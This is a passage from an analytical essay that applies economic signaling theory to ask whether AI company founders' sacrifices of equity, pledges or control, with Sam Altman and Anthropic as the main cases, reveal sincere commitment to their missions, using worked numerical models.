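Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the company, a worker's effort equals the probability of success, and effort costs the worker half its square. A worker who is indifferent to the mission works only for a bonus. The most profitable bonus for the company is 0.3, which produces a 30% chance of success and leaves it with 0.09 on average. If a worker values success at 0.4 for its own sake, the most profitable bonus is only 0.1, which produces a 50% chance of success and leaves the company with 0.25 on average.

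Applicants can't see whether a founder shares their mission, so a credible sacrifice could help them find one who does. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has described this kind of sorting, though she credited it to openness about the company's values. In an interview for Gamboa (2026), *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, she acknowledged that some company choices might conflict with its commercial interests. She said being honest about this had served the company well "because people who like that really like us", while others go elsewhere.

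Once they have joined, such staff can hold the founder to the mission. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching employers and workers by mission can entrench resistance to change, and a founder who abandons the mission would face that resistance. In the invented example above, the worker who valued success at 0.4 no longer cares about it once the founder drops the mission. The company has to triple her bonus to 0.3, and its gain from her work still falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A strategic founder who has hired many people like her will find it expensive to abandon the mission. But this holds only if the staff notice the change and are free to leave, and they may put up with it if their own shares are rising fast.

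Ghatak later gave a less favorable account with Hannes Mueller. They point out that the benefits in the earlier model come from the match between worker and employer, whether or not the firm is a nonprofit. Giving up profit has a separate effect. Suppose a manager and a worker both want a project to succeed. If the worker knows the manager will step in when she slacks, she is tempted to slack, and the manager has to pay her more to prevent it. A manager who has given up the profit has less reason to step in, so the worker knows that the project depends on her and will work for less, which benefits the manager and leaves the worker with more of the burden.

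Workers accept this only when there are more motivated workers than jobs. Ghatak and Mueller show that when motivated workers are scarce, for-profit firms outbid nonprofits for them. Top AI researchers are scarce, so on this account they would have no reason to prefer a founder just for giving up the profit. A sacrifice would attract them only if it were evidence about the mission. But Ghatak and Mueller deliberately leave hidden quality out of their model, and they accept that combining it with Hansmann's theory would soften their conclusions.

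### Which acts count as signals of good intent

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, by Sarita Rosenstock of the University of Melbourne, takes a broader view of signals. It starts with a game in which a sender sees how a coin landed and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who has to guess the result. Both win if the guess is right. Neither message means anything at first, but the players repeat whatever worked, and eventually one message comes to mean heads. This can also happen without any reasoning if successful habits spread.

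If one message costs more than the other, the players do better to use it for the rarer result. Suppose the coin lands heads one time in ten, and one message costs 1 to send while the other is free. Using the costly message for heads costs an average of 0.1 a round, and using it for tails costs 0.9. By analogy, if sincere founders are rare, one would expect a costly act to become the sign of sincerity. But a strategic founder gains by misleading others, which no player in the coin game does.

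When a sender may want to mislead, Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle must be agile to leap high in front of a predator, but a harmless frog can copy the bright colours of a poisonous one. Cost can make up for a signal being easy to fake, provided it doesn't weigh too heavily on honest senders. Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor had earlier modeled players who meet repeatedly and can apologize after cheating. In their model, cooperation could develop despite insincere apologies if apologizing was costly or hard to fake, the players met often enough, and some were willing to accept apologies before they had good reason to.

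For Rosenstock, a beneficence signal is anything observable that helps others judge whether a developer's technology and conduct are likely to benefit society. Agreeing to an independent audit can be one, and so can a company's silence on a subject, whether or not the company meant anything by it. Published ethical principles are not enough on their own, because they are informative only if the companies that publish them reliably behave better. Forgone equity, donation pledges and ceded control could all qualify, although Rosenstock discusses none of them. The framework has no formal model of an AI company, so it can't be used to work out how large a sacrifice would have to be to be informative.

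Rosenstock therefore gives only limited support for reading sacrifices as signs of sincerity. Two people may make the same ethical commitment, one honestly and the other to please customers and regulators, and Rosenstock holds that there is no way to detect the difference in intention. Receivers can instead look for evidence of how a company will behave. Rosenstock also warns that people start to imitate a signal once others reward it, which makes the signal less meaningful. On that reasoning, a founder who refused equity before people admired such refusals gives better evidence than one who refuses it afterward.

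### How rare the sacrifice is

Few technology founders refuse equity, and defenders of founders such as Altman can reasonably point to that rarity. If refusing equity met the costliness condition, strategic founders would avoid it, so refusals would be rare if most founders were strategic.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 technology founders are sincere and the other 900 are strategic, and that 20% of the sincere founders and 1% of the strategic ones refuse equity. Then 20 sincere founders and 9 strategic ones refuse. An observer who sees a founder refuse should raise the probability that the founder is sincere from 10% to 69% (20 of 29). Refusing equity is then strong evidence of sincerity, even though most sincere founders don't do it.

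Those figures also show why keeping equity is only weak evidence of insincerity. Of the 971 founders who keep it, 80 are sincere, or about 8%, slightly below the receiver's initial estimate of 10%. A sincere founder may keep shares for the votes to protect the mission or the money to fund it. Some have no need to prove their sincerity. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have convinced everyone of her commitment to the poor while running a for-profit firm.

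However rare it is, refusing equity is evidence of sincerity only if sincere founders do it more often than strategic ones, and that may depend on the industry. In the example, the 9 strategic founders who refuse might all be among 30 strategic founders whose companies badly need public trust, which would make the refusal rate in that group 30%. If sincere founders of such companies refuse at the usual 20%, a refusal there is evidence against sincerity. AI companies need public trust more than most, so the rates among technology founders in general may not apply to them.

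### Arrangements that bind

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a selfish founder makes the better product because she can't take the profit, and she would go back to making the worse one if she could. They say that nonprofit status is a valuable commitment only if the founder can't collect the money and then convert the firm into a for-profit. American hospitals do convert, although the law restricts what can happen to the profits. A founder who refuses shares but expects to accept some next year already has an owner's reason to cut corners. Under the model, receivers have no reason to trust that founder unless they can read the refusal itself as a signal.

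Oxford Law Blogs (2025) listed OpenAI "for now" alongside Anthropic, Patagonia and IKEA in a discussion of why some businesses organize around a purpose. OpenAI's status was already in doubt because it had announced in late 2024 that it would move to a for-profit structure. The nonprofit kept control after the change in 2025, and that control is what remains of the original constraint.

Glaeser and Shleifer's argument extends to boards. They observe that nonprofits' board members usually have little interest in perks, or are donors with a reason to restrict them, and that this strengthens the commitment to quality. A board or trust with no stake in the share price could do the same for an AI company if the founders can't overrule it. It would also partly answer Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, who told Gamboa that AI companies can't be responsible for "their own definition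 of what their altruistic mandate is". But DeVaan wants the public to decide that, so a board chosen inside the company would not satisfy her.

A donation pledge fits the model less well, because the founder keeps the shares until she gives them away. Suppose she will certainly give away 80% of them. Each extra dollar of share value then gives her 20 cents to spend and 80 cents to donate. If she values a donated dollar half as much as one she spends, the extra dollar is worth 60 cents to her, and she has less reason than an ordinary owner to raise the share price. If she values the two equally, the extra dollar is worth a full dollar to her, and the pledge doesn't weaken her incentive.

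## The case that a strategic founder would make the same sacrifices

The selfish founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model wants cash but settles for perks, so giving up money is a good test of whether a founder is selfish in that way. Sceptics can answer that an AI company may attract other kinds of strategic founder, who want power more than money, enjoy admiration, are too rich to miss a few billion dollars, or are waiting for a larger reward. Any of them might give up a fortune as readily as a sincere founder would.

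### Power and a place in history

A founder who wants to steer the development of AI needs her directors to keep her in charge, and she needs support from investors, staff and governments. All of them may worry less about a leader who owns no shares, so refusing shares can give her more influence over AI.

Suppose that refusing a $10 billion stake raises a founder's chance of staying in charge from 60% to 80%. The gain from refusing is then a fifth of what staying in charge is worth to her, and the cost is $10 billion times the weight she puts on each dollar.

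| What the founder wants | Weight on a dollar | Value of staying in charge | Gain from refusing | Cost of refusing | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | $5bn | $1bn | $10bn | no |
| Power | 0.1 | $20bn | $4bn | $1bn | yes |
| The mission | 0.2 | $20bn | $4bn | $2bn | yes |

A receiver who at first thinks the three types of founder equally likely can rule out the first after seeing a refusal. The chance that the founder is sincere rises from one in three to one in two, but so does the chance that she is after power. The receiver can't tell these two types apart from the refusal, because both need to stay in charge and differ only in what they would do with that control.

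Fame may further offset the sacrifice, since people admire renunciation. A founder who wants historians to remember her as the person who built safe AI and took nothing for it gets part of what she wants by refusing the reward. Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that Altman counted "impact" among the "selfish" benefits of running OpenAI without shares.

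### A founder who is already rich

In Spence's model, applicants differ in one hidden trait, which determines their cost of schooling. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ in two hidden traits. The first is a person's natural action, which is what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. The second is her gaming ability, which determines how easily she can do more than that to impress an observer.

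Wealth can give a founder gaming ability. Economists often assume that a person's satisfaction rises by the same amount each time her wealth doubles. On that assumption, a founder with $10 million who refuses a $1 billion stake passes up almost seven doublings, while one who already has $2 billion passes up about 0.6 of a doubling. The poorer founder therefore gives up about eleven times as much satisfaction. Even if she is sincere and minds losing wealth only a fifth as much as a strategic founder would, she gives up more than twice as much as a strategic founder with $2 billion.

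*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses a simple version of the model, in which a person's action equals their natural action plus an amount proportional to both the incentive and their gaming ability. The next table applies it to four equally common types of founder. With nobody watching, sincere founders would give up $4 billion and strategic founders nothing. Each founder also gives up an amount equal to their gaming ability times the stakes, meaning how much they gain by impressing people. Gaming ability is 3 for rich founders and 1 for the others.

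| Founder | Sacrifice when stakes are 1 | Stakes are 2 | Stakes are 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, modest means | $1bn | $2bn | $3bn |
| Strategic, rich | $3bn | $6bn | $9bn |
| Sincere, modest means | $5bn | $6bn | $7bn |
| Sincere, rich | $7bn | $10bn | $13bn |

At the lowest stakes, both sincere founders give up more than either strategic one. When the stakes double, the rich strategic founder and the sincere founder of modest means both give up $6 billion, and a receiver can't tell them apart. At the highest stakes, the rich strategic founder gives up more than the sincere founder of modest means. Differences in natural willingness account for 80% of the variation in sacrifices in the first column, 50% in the second and 31% in the third. With only four founders, a receiver who knew the whole table could still identify each founder from the sacrifices in the third column, but real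 founders have many different levels of wealth and willingness, and their sacrifices overlap.

Frankel and Kartik find the same pattern in a much broader set of cases. As the incentive to take higher actions grows, observers learn more about people's ability to game the signal and less about what they would do without that incentive. They also find that showing an action to more observers can leave the original observers worse informed. An engineer might learn a good deal from a founder who refuses shares in front of twenty employees. If investors, journalists and legislators will also hear of the refusal, the founder has more to gain from it, and the engineer learns less.

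In *Mixed signals*, Bracha and Vesterlund warn that observers can draw false inferences when they take an act as evidence of one trait and it reflects two. They study charitable giving, where a visible donation may reveal the donor's income as well as her generosity. According to Robison, Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator and mentored Altman, offered both wealth and a liking for power as explanations for why Altman worked without shares.

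Receivers could protect themselves by reacting less to the signal. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a naive observer who forgets that people respond to incentives might put a weight of 1 on each extra unit of the action. Once both sides have adjusted to each other, the weight might settle at 0.7. An observer who could commit to a rule in advance would choose less, say 0.6, because people would then exaggerate less and their actions would be more informative. A regulator could perhaps commit to giving founders only modest credit for their sacrifices. Competing investors and employers would find that harder, since anyone who ignored useful information would lose out to the others.

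### Esteem for visible generosity

Bénabou and Tirole point out in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) that fewer than 1% of charitable donations are anonymous, although people admire anonymous gifts most. In their model, whether a person does a good deed depends on how much she cares about the cause, any material reward and what others will think of her. Observers see only the deed. They could allow for the desire for esteem and work out her other motives if everyone wanted esteem equally, but some people want it much more than others, and publicity magnifies the difference.

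Suppose founders differ as widely in their desire for esteem as in their generosity, and they get no material reward. For each extra unit a founder gives up, observers raise their estimate of her generosity by a weight w. She gives up an amount equal to her generosity plus v times w times her desire for esteem, where v is the visibility of the sacrifice. If observers put more weight on sacrifices, esteem-seekers make bigger ones, which gives observers a reason to put less weight on them. The two effects balance where w = 1/(1 + v²w²).

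| Visibility (v) | Weight observers give each unit (w) | Units given up for esteem by the average founder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 |

When visibility rises from 10 to 30, the average founder gives up one more unit, and observers learn half as much from each unit as before. Publicity therefore increases generosity, though with diminishing effect, and makes generosity a poorer guide to motive. This problem especially affects public donation pledges, because the founder gains esteem on signing and donates later, if at all.

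Material rewards have a similar effect. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% did, and when the women could give the money to a cancer charity, 53% did. Payment had no statistically significant effect on the men. Bénabou and Tirole argue that the payment spoiled the good impression that donating would otherwise make, and that the women cared more about that impression. The easier hiring and patient regulators that a founder's sacrifice can bring are comparable to the $7, but the founder can't give them to a charity.

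Bénabou and Tirole show why turning down a reward may not improve a person's reputation, although the women's response to the charity option suggests it can. Suppose some people care only about their image and the rest don't care about it at all. Those who don't care always accept the reward, because refusing would cost them money and bring them nothing they want. Anyone who refuses therefore reveals that she is acting for her image. The image-seekers foresee this and accept too, so nobody refuses.

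Applied to founders, the argument reverses the usual view of forgone equity, because a founder who didn't care about appearances would take the shares and spend the proceeds on the mission. This extreme case doesn't exactly describe the founders who do refuse shares, and it leaves out those who refuse them to remove their own temptation to cut corners, the most important motive in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. Sceptics can still ask a founder who refused why she didn't take the money and use it well.

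### Waiting for higher stakes

The sacrifice may also be preparation for a later betrayal. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The person being judged gains by building a reputation for reliable conduct, and Sobel worked out when it is worth exploiting that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) summarized the idea in *Reputation Pays*, writing that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to increase his future opportunities.

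Suppose an adviser tells a client which of many projects to back, once now with a stake of 1 and once later with a stake of 10. The client gains the stake if she backs the right project, loses it if she backs a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses if she backs none. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, who always tells the truth. Otherwise he is an enemy, who gains whatever she loses and vice versa.

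| Enemy's plan | Enemy's result now | Enemy's result later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | +1 | 0, because the client no longer listens | +1 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | −1 | +10 | +9 |

The enemy tells the truth now. Since a friend does the same, the client learns nothing from it and still sees a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend. She follows his second tip because doing so gains her 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and she loses 10 if he is an enemy. The enemy prefers to wait whenever the later stake is more than twice the present one. If the stakes were 10 now and 1 later, he would lie immediately.

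A more suspicious client learns more from a truthful first tip, but still only a little. Suppose she thinks there is only a 40% chance that he is a friend. If an enemy always told the truth at first, he would gain nothing, because she would still see a 40% chance and ignore the second tip. In equilibrium, an enemy's first tip is truthful two times in three. A truthful first tip then raises her estimate from 40% to 50%, and she follows the second tip one time in five, just often enough to leave an enemy indifferent between lying at once and telling the truth first.

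A founder's early sacrifice is like the honest first tip. She may give up $1 billion while the company is young, keep to the mission for years, and then abandon it when doing so is worth far more than she gave up. In the example, good conduct is least informative when people expect the stakes to rise steeply, as many in the AI industry do.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows how rising stakes can keep a biased person cooperative. In the model, an adviser knows which of two figures, 0 or 1, is right for each decision. The person who decides may secretly want a higher figure, and if so she hides this so that the adviser will keep telling her the truth. When the potential bias is large, both do best if they begin with small decisions and move on to larger ones. If she wants a figure that is 1 too high, each decision must matter four times as much as the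 one before, and a larger bias requires faster growth. Because the stakes keep growing, she has a reason to keep her bias hidden. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind, people typically build trust early and exploit it later, which destroys the trust.

### What the imitation costs

All these accounts require the strategic founder to gain more than she gives up, counting indirect benefits. A founder who could have had billions has made a real sacrifice, and defenders can fairly ask sceptics to show what she got in return that was worth more.

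A founder who wants power could use money to get it, through votes attached to shares, political donations or a rival company. If that raised the weight she puts on a dollar from 0.1 to 0.5, refusing the $10 billion stake would cost her $5 billion and gain her $4 billion, so she would keep the shares. The argument from power is therefore strongest when she can stay in charge without owning anything, as the head of a company controlled by a nonprofit might.

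A founder's wealth explains her refusal of a stake less well as the stake grows. A founder with $2 billion who refuses a stake worth $100 billion passes up 5.7 doublings of her wealth, close to what the founder with $10 million passed up by refusing $1 billion. Being rich makes it easy to refuse a stake about the size of one's fortune but not one fifty times as large, provided the founder expected the stake to be worth that much when she refused it.

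Each sacrifice also earns less esteem as observers grow suspicious. At a visibility of 30, each unit given up improves a founder's reputation by only a tenth as much as it would if observers took it at face value. This suspicion reduces the reward for faking but doesn't eliminate it, because a larger audience multiplies the remaining esteem. In the table, the founder still gives up more for esteem as visibility rises.

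Waiting is risky too. If the enemy in the two-period example thinks there may not be another tip, telling the truth now is worthwhile only if the chance of a second tip is above 20% (−1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1). A founder in a young company might well put her chance of ever holding great power below that, in which case she would do better to take the money while she could.

A founder who has given up both shares and control could still be seeking admiration. She could also be waiting to betray the mission later, but that makes sense only if she expects to have the power to do it. If she can't get that power back, the argument that she is waiting fails.

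### Facts that would tell the accounts apart

An observer would want to know how rich the founder already was when she made the sacrifice, and who knew about it. A founder who wants esteem gains nothing from a sacrifice that nobody hears about, so one that she kept quiet and others discovered years later is better evidence of sincerity than one she announced. Such evidence will be scarce, because a sacrifice can't reassure anyone while it is secret. But Bénabou and Tirole argue that people who want esteem may keep quiet about their good deeds in the hope that others will find out.

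What the founder had left afterwards also matters. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates how much of the reward people use up in setting themselves apart. In a common family of models the share is B/(B + S), where B measures how steeply the reward rises as observers think better of someone, and S measures how steeply the cost advantage of the better types rises. If B and S are both 1, people use up half the reward on the signal. If B is 1 and S is only 0.25, they use up four fifths of it. So if sincere founders find sacrifice only slightly easier than strategic ones do, they must use up most of what trust is worth to stand out. A founder who gained enormous trust from a small sacrifice either minds losing money far less than strategic founders do or hasn't set herself apart from them.

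Both a sincere founder and one who wants power will give up shares to stay in charge. The most useful evidence for telling them apart is how each responds when someone else is about to take a decision out of her hands. A sincere founder should be willing to lose her position if she believes her successor would serve the mission better, while one who wants power should resist. The test is imperfect because a sincere founder may also resist if she thinks her successor would do worse.

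Years of good conduct are weaker evidence against the argument from timing than one occasion when the founder behaved well even though betrayal would have gained them more than they could expect from waiting. If the stakes keep rising, a strategic founder may not face such an occasion until very late.

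## The case that founders should keep their equity and control

Many investors prefer founders to keep their equity, because a founder who owns little of her company may not believe in it and has less reason to work for it. Some founders make a similar argument for keeping voting control, saying they can protect the mission only while nobody can overrule them. Defenders and sceptics of founders' sacrifices, by contrast, both tend to assume that a sincere founder would be willing to give something up.

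### Keeping shares as a sign of confidence

*Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (Leland and Pyle, 1977) models an entrepreneur who signals the quality of her project by keeping shares in it. She knows how good the project is, but the investors she needs money from don't, and they can't rely on her word because every entrepreneur would praise her own project. Keeping a large share is more convincing because it ties up her wealth in one risky business when she could have spread it over many. An owner with a good project will accept that risk to get a better price for the shares she does sell, while an owner with a poor project would rather sell everything.

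In their worked example, if the interest rate is zero and the project's returns are unrelated to the wider market, investors value the company at

V = K − R × [ln(1 − α) + α]

Here K is the project's cost, α is the share the owner keeps, and R is her risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the project's returns. The bracketed term is negative whenever she keeps a share, so the value rises with her share.

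Suppose K and R are both $10 million. The owner's gain is the true value of the shares she keeps, plus what investors pay for the rest, minus the $10 million cost and a charge for bearing risk. In this model, the charge is $5 million times the square of the fraction of shares she keeps.

| Share the owner keeps | Investors' valuation | Gain if the project is really worth $18.1m | Gain if it is really worth $8m |
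|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.0m | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | $10.2m | $1.6m | −$0.4m |
| 50% | $11.9m | $3.8m | −$1.3m |
| 80% | $18.1m | $4.9m | −$3.2m |
| 90% | $24.0m | $4.6m | −$4.4m |

The owner of the good project does best by keeping 80% of the shares, and investors then value the project correctly. The owner of the poor project loses by keeping any shares, so she can't profit by imitating the first owner. If the first owner could prove her project's quality directly, she would sell every share and gain $8.1 million. Signaling its quality by keeping shares reduces that gain by $3.2 million.

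Investors can't afford to pay more than $10 million for a company whose owner keeps no shares. Leland and Pyle point out that if investors paid more, people could start poor projects, sell them whole and pocket the difference. This reasoning may make investors suspicious of a founder without shares. But a founder who refuses shares isn't selling them, so she gets no cash from misleading anyone. The remaining, weaker suspicion is that she expected the shares to be worth little.

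If the owner of the good project were richer and minded risk half as much, she would have to keep about 92% to convince investors that it was worth $18.1 million. The same large stake is therefore a weaker signal when the founder is rich, just as a refusal of shares is.

### Evidence from new share issues

Downes and Heinkel (1982), in *Signaling and the Valuation of Unseasoned New Issues*, tested Leland and Pyle's theory on companies selling shares to the public for the first time. They found that companies whose original owners kept a larger fraction of the shares tended to be worth more, and concluded that the data were consistent with the theory.

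Ritter (1984), in a comment on their article, repeated the test on 559 American companies that went public between 1965 and 1973. The original owners had kept 72% of the equity on average. Among companies with similar earnings and investment, those whose owners kept ten percentage points more were worth about $6.3 million more, in 1980 dollars. The average company was worth $34.6 million.

Ritter pointed out that signaling isn't the only possible explanation for why owners of more valuable companies keep larger stakes. A company worth $100 million can raise $10 million by selling a tenth of itself, while one worth $50 million has to sell a fifth, so the owners of valuable companies may keep more without intending a signal. Owners with larger stakes may also run their companies better.

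The theory also implies that, among companies whose owners keep the same fraction of the equity, each extra dollar invested should add a dollar to the company's value. Ritter found that it added $2.59, though the money raised in the offering may be a poor measure of investment. The explanation based on owners' incentives fit the evidence best. Ritter called these conclusions tentative, because the results changed somewhat with the statistical method, but thought it too early to take Downes and Heinkel's evidence as proof of signaling.

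If incentives are the main reason, a founder who refuses shares may harm the company even when everyone knows she believes in it.

### What a stake does to the founder's choices

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard account of those incentives. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the company's money on her own comfort loses a dollar. If she sells 5% of the shares, she loses only 95 cents, so she spends a little more. Buyers foresee this and pay less for the shares, so the seller bears the loss. Jensen and Meckling thought reduced effort was probably a bigger problem than spending on perks, because an owner with a smaller stake has less reason to work at finding and learning about new ventures.

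*Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) reports that investors want founders to have "skin in the game". It cites one consultant's figure of about 6.5% for the median stake among male founders who had raised more than $90 million.

For a company with a mission, though, the effect of a small stake is harder to judge. Jensen and Meckling count charitable contributions, like pleasant offices, among the private benefits that a manager may buy with other people's money. Safety research that earns nothing would belong on the same list. Suppose a founder would give up 30 cents of her own money to have the company spend another dollar on it. She won't spend the dollar if she owns half the shares, because it costs her 50 cents, but she will if she owns 7%, because it costs her 7 cents and the other shareholders pay the remaining 93.

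Investors would call that waste, but a receiver who cares about safety would welcome it. Glaeser and Shleifer's case for nonprofits rests on similar reasoning. But the arithmetic works for any private aim. If the founder values being first to release a powerful model at the same 30 cents, a 7% stake lets her race ahead at the shareholders' expense. A smaller stake weakens the profit motive and leaves her freer to act on her other motives, good or bad.

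### One act, two audiences

The public and investors can both see a founder's ownership, and they may want opposite things. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. By September 2024, investors were pushing hard for him to take a stake, according to a person Goldman and colleagues interviewed. He had answered that anyone who didn't understand his motivation shouldn't invest.

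Economists have studied this problem mostly in companies that face both lenders and competitors. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) explains that a company trying to buy back its debt cheaply wants its creditors to think it weak and its competitor to think it strong. In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) analyzed a company whose investors and competitor can both see how it chooses to finance itself. The company has to consider both because the competitor's response affects its profits. They found that often all the reasonable equilibria are pooling ones, whereas earlier work with one audience had concentrated on separation.

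*Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor* (Orhun, 2011) describes how companies can hide their position by staying silent. A company with high demand and high costs wants to hide its position because it is the easiest target for a new competitor. One with low demand and high costs wants to hide its position from lenders, who would charge it more. If companies don't need to borrow, every company's position becomes known, because only the first kind has a reason to stay silent. If they do borrow, both kinds may stay silent, and then neither the competitor nor the lenders can tell them apart.

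The public isn't a competitor, so these results apply to founders only by analogy. The founder model from earlier gives a rough idea of the effect. In it, a sincere founder minds losing a dollar a fifth as much as a strategic one, trust is worth $5 billion to each, and only the sincere founder would refuse a $10 billion stake. Now suppose that investors dislike the refusal and put less money into the company, which hurts each founder as much as losing $4 billion hurts the strategic one. The refusal now costs the sincere founder the equivalent of $6 billion, more than trust is worth to her, so both founders keep their shares. Only a smaller refusal, of more than $1 billion and at most $5 billion, would still separate them. If the $4 billion figure were $6 billion instead, neither founder would refuse anything, and the public would learn nothing about either from seeing them keep their shares.

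Investors' worries don't seem to have been that severe at OpenAI. Goldman and colleagues noted that the company was reportedly seeking funds at a $150 billion valuation while its chief executive held no shares, although some investors may have expected him to get some in the restructuring then under discussion.

A second audience can also make a speaker more honest, as Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. Suppose a founder says she will put the mission ahead of the share price. If only her staff hear it, any founder would say it, sincere or not. If investors hear it too, they may pay less for the shares. Suppose the lower price is a loss of 4 to a strategic founder but only 2 to a sincere one, who cares less about money. If the staff's trust is worth 3 to each, only the sincere founder makes the statement.

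Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that its structure might produce decisions that hurt its finances and lower the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This is only slightly better evidence than a speech to employees. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a strategic founder would probably have approved the same warning.

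### What retained shares leave out

When keeping equity works as a signal, it shows only how much money the founder expects the company to make. Suppose two projects are each worth $18.1 million to their owners, but one does great harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Both owners would keep 80% of their equity, so even an outsider who knows the theory perfectly couldn't tell which project is harmful.

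A large stake gives some reassurance about dangers that would ruin the company, because a founder who secretly expected a disaster would want to sell. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that destroys a company worth $100 billion and does $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage to others is $10 billion, but a founder with 10% of the shares expects to lose only $100 million. She could easily accept that risk for the profits of moving faster.

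### Votes that let a founder refuse

The argument for keeping control doesn't depend on the founder's wealth. Suppose a product would earn a company $10 billion and do $30 billion of harm to the public. A shareholder with a thousandth of 1% of the company would gain $100,000 if the company released it. If the harm fell evenly on eight billion people, she would lose less than $4. Small shareholders like her would each do better by voting for the product, or for directors who would approve it. A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse, and the other shareholders can't vote her out for doing so.

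Shareholders aren't entirely indifferent, because large funds own shares in many companies and some of the harm would fall on those companies. But a fund would still count only the harm to its own portfolio.

Anthropic makes this kind of case for its co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through the Class F share. In the filing, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times reports that the company said it chose not to develop image and video generation models, despite their commercial appeal, so that it could put its computing power into research and safety. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

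The company gave up revenue in both cases, but neither is a clear test of founder control. A company short of computing power may have good business reasons to concentrate on fewer products, and we can't know whether ordinary shareholders would have overruled either decision.

Control can also protect a founder from shareholders who want more caution. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The activists might also have lost without a controlling founder, but they would have had a chance to persuade a majority.

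Whether founder control is good for the public therefore depends on the chance that the founder is sincere. In the example, a sincere founder prevents $30 billion of harm that shareholders would have allowed. A strategic founder approves the product, as shareholders would have, and might also use her votes to do something they would have stopped, causing, say, $60 billion of harm. In that case, founder control is better on average only if the chance that she is sincere exceeds two in three. A receiver who raised the estimate from 50% to 60% after seeing a sacrifice would still prefer the shareholders to have the votes.

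Keeping control can't show that a founder is sincere, because founders who simply like power want to keep it too. If the argument for keeping control is right, giving it up is also a harder test for sincere founders. A founder who expects shareholders to drop the mission may mind losing her votes as much as one who simply likes power, so refusing to hand them to shareholders is little evidence against her. She wouldn't have the same reason to refuse an independent body that was committed to the mission and able to overrule her.

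## Whether Sam Altman's forgone equity was costly enough to be informative

Sam Altman runs OpenAI but owns no shares in it directly. How much his refusal of equity signals depends on what the shares were worth when he turned them down. His co-founder Greg Brockman's stake is now worth nearly $30 billion, which makes Altman's refusal look like one of the largest financial sacrifices any founder has made, but in 2019 few people would have put a figure like that on a slice of OpenAI.

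### What he turned down, and when

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise billions of dollars for computing power. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times the investment for the first investors (OpenAI, 2019). Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Altman was the new company's chief executive and took no equity in it.

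Altman was already extremely wealthy and thought that owning no equity would help him stay aligned with the original mission, according to Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023). His decision put off some potential investors, who worried that he saw no upside in the project. Robison reported that Altman gave a more procedural reason in June 2023, saying he had wanted most of the board to be independent of the company. He added that he had thought of taking a single share so that people would stop asking. A June 2024 press report, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2024) reposted, also attributed the decision to a wish to limit the number of directors with shares.

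Altman said at a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He had proposed a new agency to license powerful AI models, and Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run it, and then whether he made a lot of money. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman replied, "I'm paid enough for health insurance," and Kennedy told him that he needed a lawyer or an agent.

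In September 2024, while OpenAI was raising money at a $150 billion valuation, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering giving Altman a 7% stake, worth about $10 billion. *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he told staff there were no plans for a "giant equity stake". Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said the directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would help the company and its mission, but had not decided whether to do so or how much to give.

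When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received equity worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The restructuring removed the caps on returns, so everyone who held a stake now held ordinary shares (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). Altman received no stake, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure* (2025).

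### What the trial disclosed

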